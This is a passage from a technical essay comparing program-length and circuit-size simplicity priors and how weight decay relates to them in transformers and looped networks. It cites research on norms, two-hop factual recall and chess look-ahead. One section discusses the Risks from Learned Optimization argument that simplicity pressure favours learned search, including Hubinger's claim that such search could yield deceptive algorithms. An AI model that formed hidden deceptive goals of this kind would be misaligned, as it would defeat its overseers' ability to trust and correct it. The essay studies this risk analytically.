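These preferences lead to different predictions. Suppose a learner has seen the labels of 100,000 random inputs, about a tenth of the total. Under the universal prior, the loop has a weight of 2^(−20,000), while all the programs that just store the labels have a combined weight of around 2^(−100,000). The learner concludes that the loop produced the labels and predicts the other 948,576 correctly. It does the same under either speed prior, but under a resource-bounded universal prior it does so only if the time limit allows about a billion steps.

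Under the circuit-length prior, storing the labels takes between about 100,000 and a few million bits, far fewer than the unrolled loop. Many circuits of similar size fit these labels but disagree on other inputs. *Learning algorithms from circuit lower bounds* (Pich, 2020) defines the right prediction for a new input as the output of the smallest circuit that fits the samples. Pich notes that if two smallest circuits disagree about the input, any prediction is equally good. As far as anyone knows, the learner here would do no better than flipping a coin. More data would not help, because even a table of every input's label is shorter than the unrolled loop.

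This example fits a general rule in Jacot's *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (2026). Jacot writes that learning by smallest circuit shares much of the statistical power of learning by shortest program, and falls behind mainly on tasks where the program's running time is much longer than its description.

In other cases the circuit-length prior makes confident predictions that are wrong. Suppose that four of the 20 input bits state how many times to apply the step, from 0 to 15, but that no training example requires more than ten. A circuit with ten copies of the step has about 10,000 gates and takes 266,000 bits to describe. One with 15 copies takes 416,000. Both fit the data, so the prior favors the smaller one by a factor of about 2^150,000. The smaller circuit stops after ten steps even when the input specifies twelve. A program with a loop would need extra code to stop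 at ten, so a prior on program length would favor the version without that limit.

### Adding a limit on depth

A network limits the number of successive steps as well as the total amount of work. The table compares five functions of 20 bits, with and without a limit of 32 layers of gates. One transformer layer contains many layers of gates, so these numbers are only illustrative. The "wide rule" stores 2,000 conditions, each requiring particular values for 11 of the 20 bits, and outputs 1 if any condition holds. The two loops use the 1,000-gate step, which has ten layers.

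| Function | Program length | Smallest known circuit | Smallest known circuit with at most 32 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | A small constant | 19 gates | 19 gates |
| Step repeated 20 times | 20,000 bits | 20,000 gates | 240,000 gates |
| Step repeated a million times | 20,000 bits | 240,000 gates | 240,000 gates |
| Wide rule | 57,000 bits | 22,000 gates | 22,000 gates |
| Table of random answers | 1.05 million bits | 240,000 gates | 240,000 gates |

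Both loops are simpler than the wide rule when measured by program length. When measured by circuit size, the short loop is about as complex as the wide rule, while the long loop is as complex as a table of random answers. The limit on depth makes the short loop also as complex as the table, because its 20 repetitions take 200 layers. The limit does not affect the wide rule, which needs only 15 layers.

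Jacot uses a measure that penalizes depth gradually instead of setting a limit. If the layers of a circuit have n₁, n₂, …, n_L gates, the measure is

(n₁^(2/3) + n₂^(2/3) + … + n_L^(2/3))^(3/2),

for the arrangement into layers that makes it smallest. It equals the number of gates if they all fit into one layer, and is larger otherwise. For the parity of 1,024 bits, 1,023 XOR gates in a chain score about 32,700, and the same number in a balanced tree score about 2,200.

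How much a depth limit increases circuit size also depends on the type of gate. According to Xu, if AND and OR gates may have any number of inputs, parity has a circuit of depth d with about n × 2^(n^(1/(d−1))) gates. Johan Håstad proved that the exponential growth is unavoidable. For 1,024 bits, the formula gives about 16,000 gates at depth 6 but four trillion at depth 3. The two-layer threshold circuit needs only 1,025 gates. Shallow networks can therefore compute functions that depend on counting with few gates, and a depth limit mainly affects steps that must follow one another.

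### A rule stored once per layer

A wiring list includes every copy of a repeated operation, while a transformer needs new weights only for copies in different layers. If k successive steps use a rule that takes r bits, a program or a looped network stores about r bits, and an ordinary transformer stores up to k × r. In the earlier example of a chain of managers, a table of a million people's managers takes 20 million bits, at 20 bits per person. Following a chain of five managers in one pass could require five copies of the table, or 100 million bits.

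Experiments on two-step factual questions, such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", suggest that a network whose layers don't share weights must store a fact separately for each step that uses it. In 2024 Boshi Wang and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers from scratch on invented facts. Some facts also appeared as parts of two-step questions during training, while others appeared only on their own. After very long training, the networks correctly answered new two-step questions about the facts that had appeared in such questions, but failed on questions about the others. The lower layers looked up the first fact in a question and the upper layers looked up the second. The facts that had appeared only on their own were missing from the upper layers, because nothing in training had required the network to store them there. Performance on questions about these facts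 improved when the researchers made the upper layers reuse the lower layers' weights.

Eden Biran and colleagues found signs of the same problem in pretrained language models. The models often worked out the performer in early layers and began the second lookup in later ones. When a model gave a wrong answer, the researchers copied an internal state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that it passed through some layers a second time. For up to 66% of the wrong answers, at least one such transfer led to the right one. They tried many combinations of layers for each question, so this figure overstates how often any single transfer would help. It still indicates that the model had often stored the missing fact, but in layers the computation had already passed.

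### Search against stored heuristics

The difference between programs and circuits affects an influential argument about what kind of algorithm training produces. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and four co-authors argue that a bias toward simplicity favors networks that search. A good policy for a complicated task may involve an enormous number of specific responses. Instead of storing them all, a network could compress the policy by storing a goal and a procedure for finding actions that achieve it, and computing each response when needed.

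This argument is sound for program length. In chess, for example, a typical position has about 30 legal moves. Suppose generating and evaluating a position takes 100,000 gates. A program stores this circuit once, in about 3.3 million bits, and adds a short recursive loop. Looking four half-moves ahead (two moves by each player) leads to 30^4 = 810,000 final positions. Looking six half-moves ahead leads to 729 million, but the program barely gets longer.

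A circuit that performs the search needs a separate copy of the evaluation for each position. Searching four half-moves ahead takes about 8 × 10^10 gates, and searching two more multiplies that number by 900. Good pruning, which skips unpromising moves, reduces the number of copies, but the number still grows with depth. The circuit-length prior would give more weight to any collection of stored heuristics that plays equally well with fewer gates.

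A transformer is somewhere in between. It can evaluate many positions in parallel with the same weights if it has room for them, so a broad search doesn't need more weights. But each further half-move needs more sequential steps, and the later layers need their own copy of the rules for moving pieces. A short look-ahead along a few promising lines is therefore much more plausible than a full search.

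The best evidence about trained networks is consistent with this. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a transformer that outputs a move in a single pass. On difficult puzzles, they changed the network's internal activations one square at a time. Changes at the square where a piece would land later in the best line often affected the network's choice much more than changes at other squares. They also found attention heads that carry information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe trained on the activations predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy in positions where the network rated a single line as best. In a follow-up, Diogo Cruz reported that the network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead and processes more than one line.

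These experiments show that 15 layers of trained weights can do some look-ahead, but not that they run a general search that generates moves and compares the resulting positions by a stored goal. The network also has little room for such a search. It keeps 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or about 790,000 bits at 16 bits per number, and the pieces on one board take about 237 bits. Even if it used all of this space for boards, it could hold about 3,300 at a time, far fewer than the 27,000 positions after three half-moves. The network probably combines a lot of stored pattern recognition with narrow look-ahead where the patterns are not enough.

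Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict, in a single pass, the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine that uses search. Without explicit search of its own, the transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895 against human players on the website Lichess. Its training data contained the results of a huge number of searches, much as the table in the iteration example contained the results of a loop. We can't tell from its rating alone whether it also learned to look ahead.

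Penalizing search does not make a circuit prior safe. Hubinger has argued that the smallest circuit for a hard task might search over algorithms, and that the search needing the least computation would tend to find simple algorithms, including deceptive ones, rather than fast ones.

### When the model can write down its steps

When a model generates text and reads it back, a longer computation takes more tokens instead of more weights, so the weights need to contain a rule only once. In the iteration example, the model could write down the 20-bit state after each step. With a vocabulary of 50,000, a state takes two tokens, so a million repetitions take two million tokens, or about two minutes at the speed of the Taalas chip. Only the latest state has to remain in the context window, provided the model also keeps count of the steps. The weights need to implement only the 1,000-gate circuit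 for one step, which is small enough for one pass. However, a single mistake spoils the final answer because each step scrambles the state. With an average of one random error per million steps, the model would finish without a mistake about 37% of the time.

Two-step factual questions also become easier. After the model has written "John Lennon", the next pass can look up his spouse in the early layers, so the later layers do not need their own copy of the fact. In 2024 Mikita Balesni and colleagues trained language models on invented facts in separate documents, then asked questions that combined two of them. The models could answer when they wrote out their reasoning, but otherwise did no better than chance. In later experiments, the models could combine an invented fact with one learned in pretraining, even without written reasoning. Pretraining may store familiar facts at several depths,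 though the experiments do not establish this.

Which prior this resembles depends on whether training penalizes long answers. If the model may write up to a fixed number of tokens without penalty, a rule's length depends only on the weights, as in a resource-bounded universal prior. If training subtracts some reward for every token, the total penalty on a rule is its length plus its running time, as in KT complexity.

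A model that reasons in text can also search with a smaller circuit. It can write down a plan, judge it, and write another, using the same layers to judge each one, so a longer search doesn't require more copies of the circuitry. The argument from *Risks from Learned Optimization* therefore applies more directly to such a model than to a single forward pass. Stored heuristics still have an advantage whenever there is pressure to use fewer tokens, because a model that recognizes the right action doesn't have to write out the alternatives.

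## Which kind of length training penalizes

In most training runs, the closest thing to a penalty on complexity is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly after each update, for example by multiplying it by 0.9999. In plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as adding a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) lists other features of training that tend to keep weights small, including random noise, early stopping and the choice of starting weights. No training procedure measures the length of a circuit or program, but if the size of the weights corresponds to some kind of length, training penalizes that length.

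A norm measures the overall size of the weights, for instance by adding up their squares or absolute values. Networks that compute the same function can have different norms. If we double the weights going into a ReLU neuron and halve the weights coming out, the sum of squares changes but the network's output doesn't. The useful number for a function is therefore the smallest norm of any network that computes it. Theorists have related this number to circuit size in some architectures and to program length in others.

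### Formulas in two-layer networks

The comparison is easiest when the norm simply counts weights. Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025), in *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, studied two-layer networks with binary inputs, in which every first-layer weight is −1, 0 or 1. They set each neuron's bias to 1 minus the number of its +1 weights. A neuron with weight 1 on x, 1 on y and −1 on z then has a bias of −1 and computes

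ReLU(x + y − z − 1).

This is 1 when x and y are 1 and z is 0, and 0 otherwise, so the neuron computes x AND y AND NOT z. The second layer outputs 1 if any neuron does. The network is an OR of ANDs, and one extra setting can reverse its answer.

Each nonzero first-layer weight corresponds to one appearance of a variable in this formula and has a square of 1, so the sum of the squared weights equals the formula's length. *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (Mingard, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, concludes that the smallest first-layer norm for a function is the length of its shortest OR of ANDs.

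An OR of ANDs is a circuit of depth two, and its length can differ greatly from both general circuit size and program length. The parity of seven bits, written this way, needs one AND for each of the 64 patterns with an odd number of 1s. Each AND includes all seven variables, so the total length is 448. A deeper circuit needs only six XOR gates, and a program needs only a short loop. Even the two-layer threshold circuit described earlier has 7 × 7 = 49 connections in its first layer, but it uses thresholds and output signs that Mingard's networks do not allow. Small changes to an architecture can therefore change which functions have a small norm.

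Mingard also tested the effect of weight decay in these networks. He approximates that weight decay of strength λ multiplies the probability of a function with formula length K by e^(−λK). At λ = 0.01, the probability of a function of length 448 falls by a factor about 64 times larger than that of a function of length 32, the length for the parity of four bits. The approximation assumes that, among the networks that compute a given function, those with the smallest norm outweigh all the others.

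The networks had seven inputs and trained on 16 to 96 of the 128 possible input patterns. Because the weights are discrete, Mingard replaced gradient descent with a sampling method that proposes small random changes and is more likely to accept those that improve the fit or reduce the norm. Without weight decay, the networks eventually learned the parity of up to four of the inputs, but never did better than chance on the parity of six or seven. Weight decay improved the results for up to four inputs. For four, the network found the shortest formula, which has eight ANDs. For all seven, more training data lowered accuracy on new inputs. This is probably because flipping any bit reverses the answer, so a rule that gives a training input's neighbors the same answer is always wrong.

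In this small example, the penalty had the predicted effect on what the networks learned. A greedy method that resembles gradient descent gave similar results, but Mingard notes that these discrete networks differ from those used in ordinary deep learning.

### Circuit size in residual networks

Jacot studies deep residual networks, which have real-valued weights and the same kind of residual connections as transformers. His norm adds up the absolute values of the weights, each multiplied by how strongly it affects the output. In simplified form,

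R = |w₁| × s₁ + |w₂| × s₂ + …,

where sᵢ is the typical change in the output for each unit of change in wᵢ. A large weight that has no effect on the output adds nothing to R. Ordinary weight decay penalizes such a weight as much as any other of the same size, so a theorem about R does not immediately apply to it.

Jacot proves that a function with a small norm has a small circuit, and that a function with a small circuit has a small norm. The argument from norm to circuit is about pruning. For each weight, draw a random whole number with average λᵢ, and multiply the weight by that number divided by λᵢ. The weight keeps its value on average, but if λᵢ is 0.1, it becomes 0 about 90% of the time. Write aᵢ for |wᵢ| × sᵢ. The random changes add a squared error of about aᵢ²/λᵢ for each weight, and the expected number of weights left is at most the sum of the λᵢ. To keep the total error at ε, choose

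λᵢ = aᵢ × R / ε².

The squared errors then add up to ε², and the λᵢ add up to R²/ε². With R = 10 and ε = 0.1, about 10,000 connections are enough, whether the network started with a million or a billion. Turning these connections into gates multiplies the count by only a logarithmic factor. This calculation treats the output as a linear function of small changes in the weights, so Jacot's rigorous proof uses a more complicated version of R.

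In the other direction, he builds a network from a circuit. If we represent true as 1 and false as −1, AND becomes the minimum of two numbers, OR becomes the maximum, and NOT becomes a change of sign. A few neurons can compute each of these, since for example

max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a).

The minimum and maximum each pass on one of their inputs unchanged, so an error in an intermediate value doesn't grow on its way to the output. The factors sᵢ therefore stay small even in a deep network, and R grows roughly with the number of gates. When the inputs are real numbers, the network must first convert them to binary. A tiny change in a number can flip many of its binary digits, so the network evaluates the circuit at several nearby grid points and blends the answers.

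The result covers functions that are "harder than Monte Carlo". Estimating an average to within ε by random sampling takes about 1/ε² samples. Jacot considers functions whose circuit size may grow even faster than 1/ε² as the permitted error ε shrinks. If the size grows like 1/ε³, for example, halving the error requires eight times as many gates. In this regime, the complexity of a sum of functions is at most a constant times the sum of their complexities. Jacot infers an exponent of about 18, far above the Monte Carlo threshold of 2, from the rate at which language models improve with more data.

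There is a gap between the two bounds because translating a circuit into a network and back can square the number of gates. Minimizing R therefore guarantees only a circuit with at most the square of the smallest possible number of gates. If the smallest circuit has 500 gates, the guarantee allows 250,000, more than any function of 20 bits needs. Jacot suspects that this worst case arises only for irregular functions, and he obtains better bounds for functions built from smooth steps. If every step has 12 inputs and can be differentiated three times, the guaranteed exponent is 5, compared with an optimal 4 and a worst case of 8.

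Both bounds also include a term for smoothness. A tiny circuit can compute a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at a threshold, since it only has to compare the input with that threshold, but a network with a small norm cannot reproduce the jump accurately. Jacot's norm therefore measures a mixture of circuit size and smoothness.

The bound for building a network uses the measure from the previous section that favors wide, shallow circuits. For a circuit of 100 layers, this measure is at most ten times the number of gates. Jacot says the measure probably appears only because of his proof or how he defined R, in which case a better theorem would use plain circuit size. Otherwise, keeping this norm small would also discourage long chains of steps, even in networks with enough layers to carry them out.

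### Program length in looped networks

Musat studies looped transformers, which apply the same layers again and again. His version adds one token of working space per step and stops when a particular neuron signals it to. Each weight is an integer multiple of a fixed δ, up to a maximum size. The values inside the network are exact fractions, so only the weights have constant precision.

For any p of at least 1, add up the p-th powers of the absolute weights and divide by δ^p. Musat proves that the smallest possible total for a function f approaches

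K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f) grows, in the sense that their ratio tends to 1. The choice p = 2 gives the sum of squares that weight decay penalizes. This formula increases with K(f), so among functions with very long shortest programs, a much shorter program means a smaller norm.

The logarithm appears because the positions of the nonzero weights carry most of the information. Suppose a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix contains ten weights equal to δ and is otherwise zero. The values carry no information because they are all the same. But there are about 3 × 10^53 ways to place the ten weights, so their positions can store about 177 bits, or almost 18 bits per weight.

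This limits how short a network's description can be in both directions. Suppose a looped network has N nonzero weights. Neurons with no nonzero incoming weights do nothing, so we can remove them, which leaves roughly N neurons at most. Recording where a weight comes from then takes about log₂ N bits, and recording everything else takes a constant number of bits per weight. A program can read this list and simulate the network, so

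K(f) ≤ N log₂ N + a constant × N.

A function with a long shortest program therefore needs many nonzero weights, each of which adds at least 1 to the total.

For the opposite direction, Musat stores a program in the pattern of zeros and nonzeros in one large matrix. Two counters track a row and a column, and a small circuit reads the entry at that position. The network copies the program into its context one bit at a time, then acts as a universal machine to run it. Running the program for longer takes more steps but no more weights.

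The two quantities approach each other slowly. For a program of a million bits, K / log₂ K is about 50,000, but the matrix in Musat's proof has about 375,000 nonzero entries. For a billion bits, the numbers are 33 million and 97 million. A proof that needs fewer nonzero entries might narrow this gap, but the current theorem is imprecise for programs of ordinary length.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument depends on a smallest nonzero weight. A neuron that receives the same signal from 100 others, each with weight 0.01, gets the same total as from one connection with weight 1, but the sum of squared weights is 0.01 instead of 1. If weights can be arbitrarily small, penalizing squares therefore favors spreading a connection over many copies, and the norm no longer reflects the number of nonzero weights. Musat limits this spreading by restricting weights to multiples of δ, but the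 16-bit BF16 format allows values down to about 10^(−38), so there the limit has almost no practical effect. The theorem describes networks with three-valued or other very coarse weights much better than networks whose weights can shrink almost to zero.

Musat also shows that minimizing the training loss plus a weight penalty compresses the data about as well as the best single hypothesis under the universal prior. This requires the penalty's strength to grow with the logarithm of the task's complexity, and the result again holds in the limit of very complex tasks.

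### Random weights

Musat's theorem concerns the smallest network for each function, while the universal prior adds up the probability of all programs that compute it. To compare the two, he considers a sequence of ever larger looped transformers and draws all the weights in each one independently from the same distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the probability of a network with a small norm falls to zero. If that number stays finite, almost none of the networks ever output anything, because a few nonzero weights scattered over a huge network almost never form a path from input to output.

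A universal prior gives every short, working program a fixed share of the probability, and small-norm networks do not get such a share in either case. Musat describes this as a partial negative result. A network with many nonzero weights might still compute a function that a short program could also compute, because most of those weights might not affect the output. He leaves open whether this happens often enough to produce something like a universal prior, so Bushnaq's conjecture that networks can imitate programs efficiently is still undecided.

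Giving each function a weight of β^(−N), where N is its smallest norm in units of δ^p and β is a fixed base, also fails to define a prior, because the weights would add up to infinity. There are roughly 2^(N log₂ N) functions with a smallest norm of up to N, and for large N this exceeds β^N for every β.

Musat contrasts his finding with positive results for networks without loops by Mingard, Rees and colleagues, in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. They repeatedly gave a network random weights and recorded which function it computed. Mingard's thesis describes 100 million such draws for a network with ten layers and seven binary inputs. Functions whose 128 outputs formed a repetitive string came up far more often than functions with irregular outputs, and a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with the complexity of its string. When the researchers made the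 random starting weights larger, this bias weakened, and trained networks generalized worse on simple functions.

These experiments used Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is based on how often a string repeats earlier pieces of itself. It is a crude, computable substitute for program length. A function with a short program or a small circuit can still have outputs with high Lempel-Ziv complexity, as ciphers do. The experiments are good evidence that random weights tend to produce functions that are simple in some sense, but they don't establish whether circuit size or program length describes that simplicity better.

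### A penalty designed to match program length

Shaw and colleagues look for a penalty on a transformer's weights that matches program length, rather than asking which length weight decay penalizes.

They imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the inputs of a dataset, and that the sender wants to transmit the labels. The sender first transmits a network and then uses the network's predictions to encode the labels. The total length of the message is

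bits for the weights + bits for the labels given the network's predictions.

The number of bits for the weights depends on a prior that both sides agree on in advance. Shaw and colleagues prove that for some priors, the smallest total is nearly optimal. For their family of transformers, which simulate a universal machine within set limits, the smallest total is at most a constant above the best total for programs within the same limits. As the number of layers and the window size grow, the smallest total approaches the best total for any program.

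In this construction, extra tokens in front of the input hold the program, and the other weights interpret it. A short program leaves most of these tokens unused, and their values serve as padding, as in the earlier padding argument. The sender does not have to specify these values, because the receiver can fill them in at random from the prior.

They also give a version that one can try to minimize with gradient descent. Its prior for each group of weights is a mixture of several bell curves with adjustable centers and widths. Weights that cluster tightly around a few values take few bits to transmit. The proof for this version requires all layers to share their weights.

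How the program is stored also matters. Storing it in the feed-forward weights instead of in the extra tokens makes the number of weights grow with the square of the program's length. Shaw and colleagues' bound on the description grows the same way, so describing a 1,000-bit program might take on the order of a million bits. Musat also stores programs in feed-forward weights, but zero weights add nothing to his norm, so a large matrix of mostly zeros has a small norm.

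### Looping as the boundary

| Result | Architecture | Kind of length | What the theorem shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mingard and colleagues | Two layers, first-layer weights of −1, 0 or 1, biases set by a rule | Shortest OR of ANDs | The smallest first-layer norm equals this length |
| Jacot | Residual networks with real weights and a separate set for each layer | Circuit size, mixed with smoothness | Bounds in both directions, with a gap that can square the circuit size |
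| Musat | Looped transformers with constant-precision weights | Program length | The smallest norm, in units of δ^p, approaches K / log₂ K |
| Shaw and colleagues | Transformers with a growing number of layers and a growing window | Program length | For a specially designed penalty, the smallest total description is within a constant of the best program's |

The circuit results and Musat's differ mainly in whether a network can use the same weights at successive steps. A looped network can repeat a step without increasing its norm, but a network with separate weights for each layer needs a new copy of the step each time, and each copy adds to the norm. In the earlier example of a step repeated a million times, a penalty on a looped network's weights would therefore favor the loop, while a penalty on circuit size favors the stored answers.

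Shaw and colleagues calculate the same boundary. When layers share weights, the weights are coarse and the number of extra tokens is well chosen, the description takes about as many bits as the program plus the logarithm of the tape limit. If the layers do not share weights and the sender encodes them all uniformly, the description also grows in proportion to the limit on running time.

In an intermediate case, the steps repeat but the memory has a fixed size. *Descriptive Complexity for Neural Networks via Boolean Networks* analyzes networks with floating-point numbers, unlimited running time and any pattern of connections. The size of such a network is polynomially related to the size of a set of Boolean rules that repeatedly update a group of bits. Extra rounds do not lengthen the rules. Extra memory does, because each added bit needs its own rule, whereas a program on a Turing machine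 can use more tape without becoming longer.

Ordinary transformers share weights across positions but not across layers. Weight decay therefore penalizes a rule once for each layer that contains it, however many positions apply the rule in parallel. Jacot's theorem describes networks that take the whole input as one list of numbers and don't share weights between positions, so it would have to change to cover transformers. A version for transformers would presumably use a length that counts successive copies of a rule but not parallel ones.

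Generating text also creates a loop. Musat expects his result to hold for most looped architectures that are Turing complete, and he suggests how to adapt the way programs are stored for a model that must turn its internal state into a token after every step. Whether weight decay then penalizes program length depends on how the model is trained. When a model learns to predict the next token of existing text, it must make each prediction in a single pass, so keeping the weights small favors functions that are simple for a single pass to compute. When training rewards only the final answer after the model has written freely, the relevant function is the one the whole loop computes, which is closer to Musat's setting.

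### The best network and the network that training finds

The norm theorems of Jacot and Musat compare networks of every size. Jacot lets the depth and width be as large as necessary, and Musat's matrix grows with the program. But a real training run has a fixed architecture. If the smallest-norm network for a function has 1,000 layers, a 32-layer model must compute the function another way, if it can at all, and the smallest norm that works at 32 layers may be much larger than the theorem indicates.

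The theorems also concern the best possible weights, which may be very hard to find. For Musat's networks, no algorithm can find them in general. An algorithm that could always compute the smallest norm would give a lower bound on K that grows without limit, and a classical theorem rules this out. Gradient descent therefore cannot minimize the norm for every function, however long it runs.

Circuit size is computable, but Jacot notes that no known algorithm for finding the smallest circuit does much better than brute-force search. He hopes that networks avoid much of this difficulty by learning a circuit one part at a time. If the best circuit is a sum of ten small circuits, the difficulty of finding it would then depend on the largest of the ten instead of on the whole. He calls his early results promising but leaves it to future research to prove that gradient descent works this way.

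Shaw and colleagues tested directly whether training finds the solution their penalty favors. The task was to compute the parity of bit sequences, including ones longer than those in training. They used a compiler to write weights by hand for a transformer that solves the task in general, and compared it with transformers that started from random weights.

| Starting weights | Objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer sequences |
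|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Fit to the labels only | Not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Total description length | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Written by hand | Total description length | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The handwritten network's description is about 3,200 times shorter than that of the network trained from random weights with the same objective. The better solution therefore has the lower penalty, but the optimizer did not find it. All the networks fitted the training data, so training with a length penalty can fit the data perfectly and still not produce a short solution.

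To understand the failure, Shaw and colleagues trained a two-layer network to copy its input. Training from random weights again missed the compact solution they had written by hand. The prior in that solution had several narrow peaks around the few values the weights used, but in the trained network the peaks had merged into one broad hump, so every weight takes many bits to describe. Shaw and colleagues suggest this merging as one possible cause of the failure, and other optimizers or priors may do better.

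Standard weight decay has worked better on some small problems. Musat cites experiments in which it led networks to generalize long after they had memorized their training data, and others in which it helped produce the compact circular method for modular addition. Gradient descent reached a simpler solution in these cases, unlike in the failed parity experiment. But the modular addition network runs in a single pass, so it is no better evidence that training penalizes program length than that it penalizes circuit size.
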